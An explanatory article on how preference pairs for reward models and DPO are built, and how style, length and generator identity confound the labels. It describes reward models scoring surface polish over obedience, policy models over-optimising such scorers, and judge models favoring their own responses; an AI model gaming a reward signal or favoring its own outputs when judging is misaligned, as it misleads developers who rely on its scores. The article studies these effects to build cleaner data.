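# Generating all candidate responses from one model to control confounds in preference data, and the style and quality differences that remain

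## What does a reward model learn from a pair of responses?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers train it only on preference data, which consist of prompts with two responses each, one marked as better. When two different models wrote the responses, the better one often differs from the worse in more than the quality being judged. It may also be longer, better laid out, or warmer in tone. The reward model can learn any of these differences, and nobody may notice until later. Single-source generation addresses this problem by using the same model to write both responses.

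### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen (better) and one rejected (worse). To make a pair, a developer collects at least two candidate responses to the same prompt and has a person or an automated system compare them.

At first, people judged which response was better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked them to rank the responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on roughly one comparison in four the label depended on which contractor gave it.

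Having people compare responses is slow and expensive, so many developers now use a judge, a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. For some tasks, they can instead use a verifier, a program or answer key that checks whether a response is correct or obeys a stated constraint. For *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) added constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to ordinary prompts and ran a small function on each response to check whether it complied.

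The choice of the rejected response matters as much as the label. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the pairs may teach coarse preferences about format and little about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses are very close, labels get noisy and expensive.

Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning, a language model in training (the policy model) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This process doesn't train either model.

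### The Bradley-Terry loss and DPO

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the reward model's score. The probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ is then

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead gives something near 100%. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

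loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

For example, the prompt might be "Explain photosynthesis in under 50 words." One response is plain and meets the limit at 27 words: "Plants use sunlight to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, which feeds them. They give off oxygen as a by-product. This happens mostly in the leaves." The other is 140 words long, with a heading, key terms in bold, a bulleted list of stages, the chemical equation and a cheerful offer to explain more. A verifier that counts words marks the plain response as chosen and the polished one as rejected.

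Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the plain response 1.0 and the polished one 2.0. The difference is −1.0, which σ converts to a 27% probability that the plain response is better, and the loss is about 1.31 (using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Once the scores reach 2.5 for the plain response and 1.0 for the polished one, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20. Scores of 102.5 and 101.0 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference. As Zhao notes, this arbitrary shift in both scores can vary from prompt to prompt, so a raw score of 2.5 does not mean "good" in absolute terms.

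Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy model on the pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave it this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy model gives to response y for prompt x, π₀ is the same probability under a fixed reference model (usually the policy model before this training), and β is a constant that controls how closely training keeps the policy model to the reference model. The formula is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward.

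The substitution comes from the known best solution to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. That solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. A policy model trained with DPO therefore contains an implicit reward model, which anyone can compute from its probabilities and the reference model's. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

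Whatever a reward model would learn from a set of pairs, DPO can teach the policy model directly, so confounds in preference data pose a similar problem for both methods.

### Why the loss rewards any feature that predicts the label

Neither loss has a term for obedience or truth. The only preference information in either is which response won. Zhao gives an example of two answers to a medical question in which the chosen answer is more cautious and the rejected one is shorter but omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater cared about caution and how much about brevity. A reward model has to infer this from many pairs, using whatever regularities they contain.

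In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, every prompt has a checkable constraint like the 50-word limit. In 800 pairs, a strong model wrote the chosen response, which follows the constraint and is more polished. The other 200 are like the photosynthesis pair, where the more polished response broke the constraint and was rejected. Suppose a scorer ignores the prompt and gives w extra points to the more polished response. At w = 0 it does no better than chance, and its average loss is log 2, about 0.69. As w grows, the loss falls on the 800 pairs and rises on the 200. The average loss is lowest at w = log 4, about 1.39, where it is 0.50. This scorer ranks 80% of the pairs correctly without using the prompt. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their own labelers' choices 72.4% of the time. That was a different and noisier task, but 80% would not have raised suspicion.

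A scorer that counted words would get all 1,000 right. One reason a trained network might still reward polish is that it can use both features. In a simple linear scorer that starts with all its weights at zero, the first training step moves each weight in proportion to the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on that feature. If each gap counts as +1 or −1, obedience averages 1 and polish averages 0.6, so the first step raises the weight on polish 60% as much as the weight on obedience. Very long training would still shift nearly all the relative weight to obedience, because it predicts every label in this example. Real labels contain mistakes, though, and the real reason for a label can be much harder to compute than the surface features that correlate with it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues this for mathematics, where checking an answer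 takes symbolic work and a Bradley-Terry model relies instead on how detailed the solution looks.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem for DPO. It divides the features of a response into core features, which decide the preference, and spurious ones, which do not, and describes two ways that training comes to rely on spurious features. In the first, as in the example, chosen responses have more of the feature on average. The second can happen without any average difference. Suppose the more polished response wins when the gap in content is wide and loses when the gap is narrow. The average difference in polish can then be zero, but polish still correlates with the content gap and so has some of its predictive power.

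Both routes depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs of the same sort does not remove them. The proof covers log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features (up to a constant for each prompt). It does not cover large neural networks, but work on neural reward models starts from much the same diagnosis. *DynaCF* (2026), which proposes a way to reweight training pairs, warns that Bradley-Terry training can encourage shortcuts when superficial differences correlate with the labels. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which also proposes a reweighting method, describes a reward model that exploits surface cues which "genuinely predict the chosen response" in its training data. Using those cues is not a mistake by the standard of that data, so a lower loss on more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

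### Style, quality and the property under test

Polish in the photosynthesis example is a confound: a feature that predicts the chosen response but is not what the label is there to measure. Most of the confounds at issue here are matters of style, meaning features of form such as length, Markdown, lists, tone and stock phrases, as distinct from content. (Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, separates style, the manner of a response, from format, its layout. Style covers both here.)

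General quality, which is harder to define, is how good a response is apart from the property under test, including how accurate, fluent, complete and useful it is. Instruction following is whether the response does what the prompt asks, including explicit constraints such as a word limit. A response can have one without the other, and Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors record them separately, rating overall quality from 1 to 7 and marking yes or no for whether the response satisfied the constraint in the instruction. The polished account of photosynthesis might well get a 6 for quality and a "no" for the constraint.

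They can also occur together. A response written to avoid the letter u may read badly, in which case the response that follows the instruction is also the clumsy one. Malik and colleagues anticipated this and checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not otherwise made the response worse.

From here on, "leakage" means information about the label that comes from style or general quality rather than from the property being tested. Moya and colleagues use the word only for the second of their two routes.

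Whether a feature is a confound depends on what the label is for. Lambert objects to calling preference training "just style transfer" because style is tied to the value of information to a reader, and many users do like longer, fuller answers. A preference for bulleted lists may belong in a dataset meant to record what people like. In a dataset built to teach word limits, the same preference is noise at best, and it favors the wrong response whenever the bulleted answer is the one that exceeds the limit.

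### Harm in training and harm in testing

A shortcut in a reward model does damage in training because the policy model learns it. In reinforcement learning, a scorer that adds 1.39 points for polish rewards the policy model for adding headings to every answer, including the answer to the 50-word request. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for departing from the starting model, to keep the policy model from over-optimising the reward. Such a penalty limits how far the policy model moves, but training still pushes it towards whatever the scorer rates highly. Best-of-N sampling has the same problem without any training, because the scorer selects the most decorated of 16 answers about photosynthesis, and drawing more samples gives it more decorated answers to select from.

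Lambert shows how the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 answered one question before and after DPO. The two answers contain similar information, but the later one is longer and has numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges, even though the developers used a variant of DPO that controls for length. One pair of answers cannot show that the preference labels rewarded layout for its own sake. Plenty of readers would prefer the second answer, but a model that habitually writes this way will do badly when someone asks for 50 words.

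Confounded preference data can also make tests misleading, even if nobody trains on it. Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs it has not seen and report its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), who designed the benchmark *RM-Bench* to resist this problem, observed that earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model to save on labelling. A reward model can then do well by recognising the stronger model's style.

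The polish-only scorer gets 80% on a benchmark with the same mix of pairs as its training data, 50% (chance) on pairs matched for polish, and 0% on pairs that all resemble the photosynthesis one. A developer who saw only the first figure might train a policy model with this scorer instead of one that scores quality and gets 75% on all three.

Liu and colleagues report a reward model's scores for three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct sentence a 50.2% chance of beating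 the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer one.

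## Why do preference datasets mix several models, and what does the mixture reveal?

Many well-known preference datasets consist of mixed-source pairs, in which two different models answered the same prompt. Mixing gives developers varied responses and sometimes lets them label pairs without collecting annotations. But each response carries traces of its generator, the model that wrote it. If some generators win more often than others, a reward model can use those traces to predict the label.

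### How UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and Orca DPO pairs draw responses

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of the same name, built from 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 models. The pool included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and small open models such as Alpaca 7B (7 billion parameters). For each prompt, four randomly chosen models each wrote one response. GPT-4 then scored all four together, from 1 to 5, on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four scored responses give up to six preference pairs per prompt.

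Chatbot Arena is a public website that collects preference labels from its visitors. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform picks the two models and shows their names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. LMSYS (2023), the research organisation that ran the site, released 33,000 of the early conversations with their votes, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) counts 20 models in that release. The platform favors pairs of similar strength, where the outcome is least certain.

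Intel's Orca DPO pairs have a much simpler design. The dataset has 12,859 prompts, each with two responses. Baselight's *Intel Orca Dialogue Pairs*, which reproduces the dataset's description, lists the sources as an OpenAI model and Llama 2 13B Chat. The OpenAI response is always the chosen one. *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo*, a tutorial from the data-labelling tool maker Argilla, identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and objects to the assumption that its response is always better.

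In fixed-role pairs, such as Intel's, one generator always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of pair quality, likewise distinguishes datasets in which a judge or reward model labels each pair from those in which a preset ranking of the generators determines every label.

### Variety, spread and free labels

Cui and colleagues mixed models to get dissimilar responses to each prompt. Two responses from one model tend to resemble each other. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap in words between responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.66 for two responses from the same model and 0.50 for responses from different models.

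Mixing strong and weak models also produces responses that vary widely in quality, which gives a judge clear differences to label. Pools have grown since 2023. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, to vary both content and quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) analyses TuluDPO, whose 272,898 pairs also contain responses from many open and commercial models.

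Always labelling one model's response as chosen and the other's as rejected also saves work, because nobody has to compare the responses, but it makes some labels wrong. When Argilla had GPT-4 Turbo score both responses in every Orca pair, the rejected response scored higher in about 2,000 pairs and another 4,000 were ties, so little more than half of the original labels matched the scores. GPT-4 Turbo came from the same company as the models that wrote the chosen responses, so any bias towards that company's models would have made the original labels look more accurate than they were.

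A more careful version of the idea uses two sizes of the same model family and labels the larger model's response as chosen. Geng and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as the "delta learning hypothesis", which holds that a reliable gap in quality between the two responses is enough for training, even if neither response is excellent. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 adopted the method. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines what else such pairs teach, which depends on how much a response reveals about the model that wrote it.

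### Identifying a model from its text

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models wrote a response to the same prompts: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They trained it on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two candidate models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

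To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Responses as written | 97.1% |
| Punctuation, Markdown and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Markdown only, all other text blanked out | 73.1% |
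| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

A classifier can identify which model wrote a response from layout alone far better than chance, but removing the layout lowers its accuracy by only two points. Most of the evidence is in word choice. GPT-4o favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". Asking for a uniform format also makes the models only slightly harder to tell apart. On four smaller open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when every prompt asked for at most 100 words in one paragraph, and to 91.4% when every prompt asked for plain text.

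Later work also finds that unedited text can be traced to its model, but its results for paraphrased text differ. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports 98.7% accuracy among seven generators, where chance is about 14%, with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. Accuracy was still 96.7% after the text was translated into another language and back, but it fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after rewriting in a different style. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on paraphrased text, so it could learn whichever marks survive paraphrasing. Their test is more relevant to reward models, because a developer who paraphrases a whole dataset before training also gives the reward model a chance to learn those marks.

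Identifying the source model is also harder when the text is unfamiliar to the classifier. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which detectors were less accurate on text from generators they had never seen. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), a method that learns how each model family writes still reached 74.27% when both the kind of text and the model version were new to it. This difficulty rarely arises when training a reward model, because the same few generators recur in thousands of pairs.

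Using two model sizes from one family makes the responses harder to tell apart, but Sun and colleagues could still distinguish Qwen2.5 7B from Qwen2.5 72B 83.4% of the time. Using the same model for both responses nearly removed the difference. When they sampled from Llama 3.1 8B with different settings for how randomly it picks words, no classifier could tell two settings apart more than 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

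These habits also pass from one model to another through training data. When Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma, a classifier could tell the two copies' responses apart 98.9% of the time. Both copies were trained on example responses rather than on preferences.

### How well one feature predicts the label in fixed-role pairs

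In a fixed-role dataset, knowing which model wrote a response is the same as knowing its label. Curci and colleagues calculated how well a single feature of a response's form identifies the model that wrote it. Take a feature f that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let p_c be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have f, and p_r the share of the rejected generator's responses that do.

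A simple rule guesses that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and flips a coin if both responses have them or neither does. The rule is certain to be right when only the chosen response has bullet points, which happens with probability p_c(1 − p_r). The coin decides with probability p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r), and it is right half the time. So

accuracy = p_c(1 − p_r) + ½ [p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)].

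Multiplying this out, the terms in p_c·p_r cancel and leave ½ + ½(p_c − p_r). If the rejected generator is the one that uses more bullet points, the opposite rule works equally well, which gives the general result:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the rejected generator in 30%. Only the chosen response has them in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and only the rejected response has them in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The rule uses no other information about the responses, so it is right in the first group and wrong in the second. In the remaining 42% of pairs, both responses or neither have bullet points, and a coin flip is right half the time. The total accuracy is 49% + 21% = 70%, which matches the formula.

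The result holds even if the two generators' use of bullet points is correlated, although the derivation assumes independence. In practice it is correlated, because a prompt that asks for a list will get bullet points from both. Accuracy exceeds one half by half the difference between the probability that only the chosen response has the feature and the probability that only the rejected response has it. That difference equals p_c − p_r, however strongly the two responses are correlated.

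A reward model can also combine features. Suppose three independent features each appear in 70% of one generator's responses and 30% of the other's. Picking the response with more of these features, and flipping a coin for ties, correctly identifies the first generator's response about 84% of the time.

Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this. The gap between p_c and p_r is a property of the two models, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of it. In 1,000 pairs, the bullet-point rule would usually score between 67% and 73%. In a million pairs, it would score within about a tenth of a point of 70%, and a reward model would have many more examples to learn the rule from.

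The gap can also be larger within one kind of prompt than over the whole dataset. For example, half of the prompts might be mathematics problems and half casual questions. The chosen generator might use bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its casual ones, while the rejected generator does the reverse. Both would then use bullet points half the time overall, so the formula would give an accuracy of 50% for the full dataset. Within each half, however, the gap would be 60 points and the accuracy 80%. A reward model takes the prompt as input as well as the response, so it can learn to favor bullet points in mathematics and penalize them in conversation. The overall averages would not show this difference. Curci and colleagues expect such cases to be common because many markers of style, such as the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final answer, belong to one subject.

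### When rotating the roles removes the gap

If many generators take turns at writing the chosen response, the quantity that matters is the average gap over all pairs:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |average of (p_c − p_r)|.

A judge could instead consider only correctness when labeling pairs from the generators that use bullet points 70% and 30% of the time. If the first generator wins 60% of the pairs, the average gap in bullet-point use between chosen and rejected responses is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the rule's accuracy falls from 70% to 54%. If each generator wins half the pairs, the gap disappears and accuracy is 50%, because each generator's responses are chosen as often as they are rejected. Two generators can produce this balance if they are evenly matched, but it is easier to arrange with a large pool, because few of its models win or lose all the time.

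Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model series in UltraFeedback so that the same writing style would appear at different levels of quality and no series would always beat another. Chatbot Arena favors pairing evenly matched models, which should also keep one model from always winning, though its designers chose this to reduce the number of votes needed.

Rotating models between the chosen and rejected roles fully cancels a feature's link to the label only if the judge decides on the wanted qualities alone and the feature is unrelated to those qualities across the pool. If stronger models write longer answers on average, length will still predict the label no matter how many models take part. Curci and colleagues leave this case open and observe that enlarging the pool has no obvious effect on it. Roles must also rotate within each kind of prompt, because a dataset where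 one model wins every mathematics comparison and another wins every conversation comparison consists of two fixed-role datasets.

Even if the average gap is zero, the feature can still be a confound because it may correlate with the size of the content gap, as Moya and colleagues showed.

### Length and style in real pairs

To measure these gaps, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset made for the small open model OLMo 2 1B and generated new responses with five fixed pairs of models. The larger model in each pair always wrote the chosen response. In the original dataset, several models had written the responses and a judge had ranked them.

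| Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |
| Several models, ranked by a judge | (same pool) | 55.3% | 64 |

On the Qwen and Gemma pairs, a scorer that always preferred the longer response would be right more than 80% of the time, which could be mistaken for the accuracy of a good reward model. On the OLMo 2 pairs, length barely predicts the label, which shows that the size of a confound depends on which generators are paired, not just on using two. In the pooled dataset, preferring the longer response gives a small advantage. Both the pool and the judge could have contributed to that, so the comparison does not isolate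 the effect of rotation.

Chosen and rejected responses can be similar in length and still differ in other ways. Curci and colleagues examined responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from two of their fixed pairs. One was an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length, and they picked the other to show how extreme the problem can get. They trained a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using only eleven features of form, including bold text, bullet points, boxed answers, the number of LaTeX symbols and a row of hash marks before the final answer. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% on one set and 100% on the other, compared with 50% for chance. A style-only classifier like this can be used to check any preference dataset.

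Some of these features could be part of the task, since a prompt may tell the model to put its answer after a row of hash marks. Curci and colleagues reply that a marker the task requires would appear in both responses and so could not distinguish them. That is true if both generators follow the instruction. If the smaller model often omits the marker, its presence partly reflects instruction following, which a reward model ought to learn. This concern applies less to bold text or to a choice between two equivalent ways of formatting a formula. The eleven features were designed for mathematics, so the figures are limited evidence of how separable the pairs are on other prompts. Policy models that Curci and colleagues trained with DPO on their fixed-role pairs generally improved less than those they trained on the original pooled data.

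Test sets have used fixed roles too. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Of the 358 pairs in its Chat section, 290 come from three subsets that each set one model against a weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B. Many reward models got nearly all of this section right. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on it, but 31.3% on a set of harder pairs written in a similar style, where the rejected response answers a slightly different prompt. The designers of the harder pairs meant them to fool judges, so the drop reflects more than the loss of a style cue. But difficulty alone would push a reward model's score towards 50%, and a score this far below chance means that the model favored some feature of the wrong responses.

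### Judges and reward models that favor particular writers

When a model judges the responses, the labels can depend directly on which model wrote them, because many models rate their own text too highly. This self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may prefer its own responses when they are in fact better.

To measure how much a judge favors its own responses, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred its own response and subtracted the share in which a panel of three other models preferred that response. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct preferred its own responses to those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so the correction removed what looked like a slight bias.

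Small models showed the strongest self-preference. Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct favored its own responses by 41.7 percentage points more than the panel did, and the 14B version by only 2.1 points. Part of the effect comes from style. When another model rewrote all responses in the same "attractive" style, the excess for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The panel's judgments only approximate true quality, and they agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test cases, so differences of two or three points don't mean much.

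More recent results conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that the judges respond to the text itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines data from an earlier study of "AI-AI bias" and finds no detectable bonus for a judge's own model. Models may favor model-written text in general, which would do less harm in a dataset where models wrote everything.

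UltraFeedback is exposed to this problem because GPT-4 was both a generator and the only judge. If models were drawn evenly from the pool, GPT-4 scored one of its own responses for 4 in 17 prompts, or about 24%. Rotation works only if the judge decides on the wanted qualities alone, and any preference GPT-4 had for its own responses would violate that condition.

Reward models show a related but weaker pattern. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on 4,800 responses that 24 generators had written to real users' prompts. To measure how much more typical a response was of one model than of others, they computed how probable the response was under that model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for a group of other models. They did this for ten language models and correlated each set of values with the reward models' scores.

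The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, or about 1% of the variation in how the reward model ranks responses. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. So a reward model might give higher scores to text that resembles one model and lower scores to text that resembles another. Fein and colleagues treat this as contamination, but their measure does not hold quality constant. If one model's typical responses are better, an unbiased reward model would also score them higher. The correlations are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much a particular model's style, as captured by this measure, affects the score.

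In a single-source pair, a fixed bonus for one generator's text would apply to both responses and cancel out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

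## How are both responses generated from one model?

A language model picks each word partly at random, so one model can give many different responses to the same prompt, some better than others. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A developer can form preference pairs from this natural variation or deliberately make one of the two responses worse. There are four procedures, which differ in what the two responses share and what determines the label.

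| Procedure | Shared by both responses | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sample one prompt repeatedly and sort with a verifier | Generator, prompt and settings | A program or answer key |
| Change the prompt for one response | Generator | Which prompt the generator received |
| Edit a good response into a bad one | Generator and much of the text | Which version has the added error |
| Sample one prompt repeatedly and keep the best and worst by score | Generator, prompt and settings | A reward model or judge |

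### Sampling and sorting with a verifier

Suppose the prompt is "How does rain form? Answer without the letter u." One model writes eight responses, and a short function searches each for a "u". Three responses pass and five fail. One passing response reads, "Water in lakes and seas warms, rises as vapor, cools high in the sky and collects into droplets. When the droplets grow heavy, they fall as rain." One failing response reads, "The sun warms water in lakes and seas, and it rises as vapor. High in the sky it cools into clouds, and the droplets fall as rain."

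The developer randomly picks one passing response and one failing response, and marks the passing one as chosen. The eight responses could form 15 such pairs, but taking only one stops prompts with an even split of passes and failures from dominating the dataset.

Both responses are 27 words long and describe much the same process in the same tone, but the second breaks the rule by using "sun" and "clouds". A reward model that scores only how well a response is written has little basis for choosing between them. Over many such pairs it should do about as well as chance, and a model has to check the constraint to do better. The procedure is supposed to use this difference to separate obeying the instruction from writing well.

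A verifier can't achieve this separation unless the same model generates both responses. Suppose a strong model satisfies the constraint 60% of the time and a weak model 20% of the time, and each writes one response per prompt. A pair is usable only if exactly one response passes. The strong model passes and the weak one fails on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of prompts, and the reverse happens on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. The strong model therefore wrote the chosen response in 48 of every 56 usable pairs, or 86%. A reward model could reach 86% accuracy on these correctly labelled pairs just by recognising the strong model's style.

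With one generator, the formula for how well a single feature predicts the label still applies, but p_c is now the share of the generator's passing responses that have the feature, and p_r is the share of its failing responses that do. For any one prompt, the two shares are equal if the feature is unrelated to passing. Whether a response contains a "u" probably has little to do with bold text, but it is related to length, because a longer response has more chances to include one.

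The procedure also loses every prompt on which all the responses pass or all fail. If each response passes with probability p, the chance that k responses include at least one of each kind is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The chance that eight responses include both a pass and a fail is 98% when the generator's pass rate is 3/8, but only 8% when it is 1%, so the usable prompts are mostly neither trivial nor nearly impossible for the generator. Adding more generators may not recover many of the rest. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced the constraints that RewardBench 2 uses, found that most language models pass the same easy prompts and fail the same hard ones.

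*Q-Reflector* (2026) shows how many prompts can drop out in practice. It trains a model to judge an action in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after the action. For each of 880 inputs, the model wrote five responses, and the developers paired responses that had the right verdict with responses that had the wrong one. They discarded responses that were cut off or broke the required format, so neither defect could reveal the label. They kept at most two pairs per input and ended up with 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs produced none. The developers sorted responses only by verdict, and the paper warns that a response with the right verdict can still give a wrong explanation.

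Verifiers can be wrong too, especially when they are generated automatically. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), language models write both the checking function for each constraint and the six test cases used to validate it. A function is accepted if it runs and passes more than 80% of the test cases, so it can fail one of the six.

### Precise instruction following in RewardBench 2

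The letter-u constraint comes from the Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2. The subset has 160 prompts, which Malik and colleagues took from people's conversations with chatbots. Each prompt comes with one response that satisfies its constraint and three that don't. A reward model has to score the satisfying response highest, so random guessing gets 25% accuracy.

All four responses to a given prompt in the subset come from the same model, but the model changes from prompt to prompt. The five models used are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Tülu 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

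Malik and colleagues call this arrangement "essential for benchmark fairness" in this subset. A response should both answer the prompt well and obey its constraint, and it isn't obvious whether a poor answer that obeys is better than an excellent one that doesn't. When the same model writes all four responses, their quality should be similar, so graders rarely face that comparison.

Generating both responses from one model doesn't control for quality if following the constraint makes the writing worse. One candidate constraint required each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, which would degrade almost any model's response. Malik and colleagues removed constraints like this one.

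Of the 21 leading reward models and judges that the paper lists, 14 scored below 50% on this subset. The best, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3%, compared with 98.4% on a subset that tests whether a response answers the right question. Reward models may learn to judge general quality more readily than whether a response follows small rules. These rules may also be hard to check, because language models process text in chunks of several letters and can easily miss a single "u".

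### JudgeBench and the case against mixed sources

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest argument for using one generator. Their benchmark, *JudgeBench*, tests whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones on difficult questions. They give three reasons against having several models answer each question and then pairing a right answer with a wrong one. Models differ in ability, so a weak model's wrong answer may be too easy to spot. Models also differ in style, so a judge can rely on style instead of checking the answer. And judges often favor their own text, a bias that is hard to measure or correct when several models contribute responses.

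Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate every response. The questions came from existing tests with known answers: college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning and mathematics problems from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired answers to the remaining questions. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

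The automatic marking created a new confound because it rejected some correct answers for unexpected formatting. In pairs containing such an answer, a judge could pick the "right" response from its format. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o mini, extract and check each answer regardless of format, and removed responses on which the two checks disagreed. The finished benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. They also built a smaller set with responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see how much the choice of generator matters.

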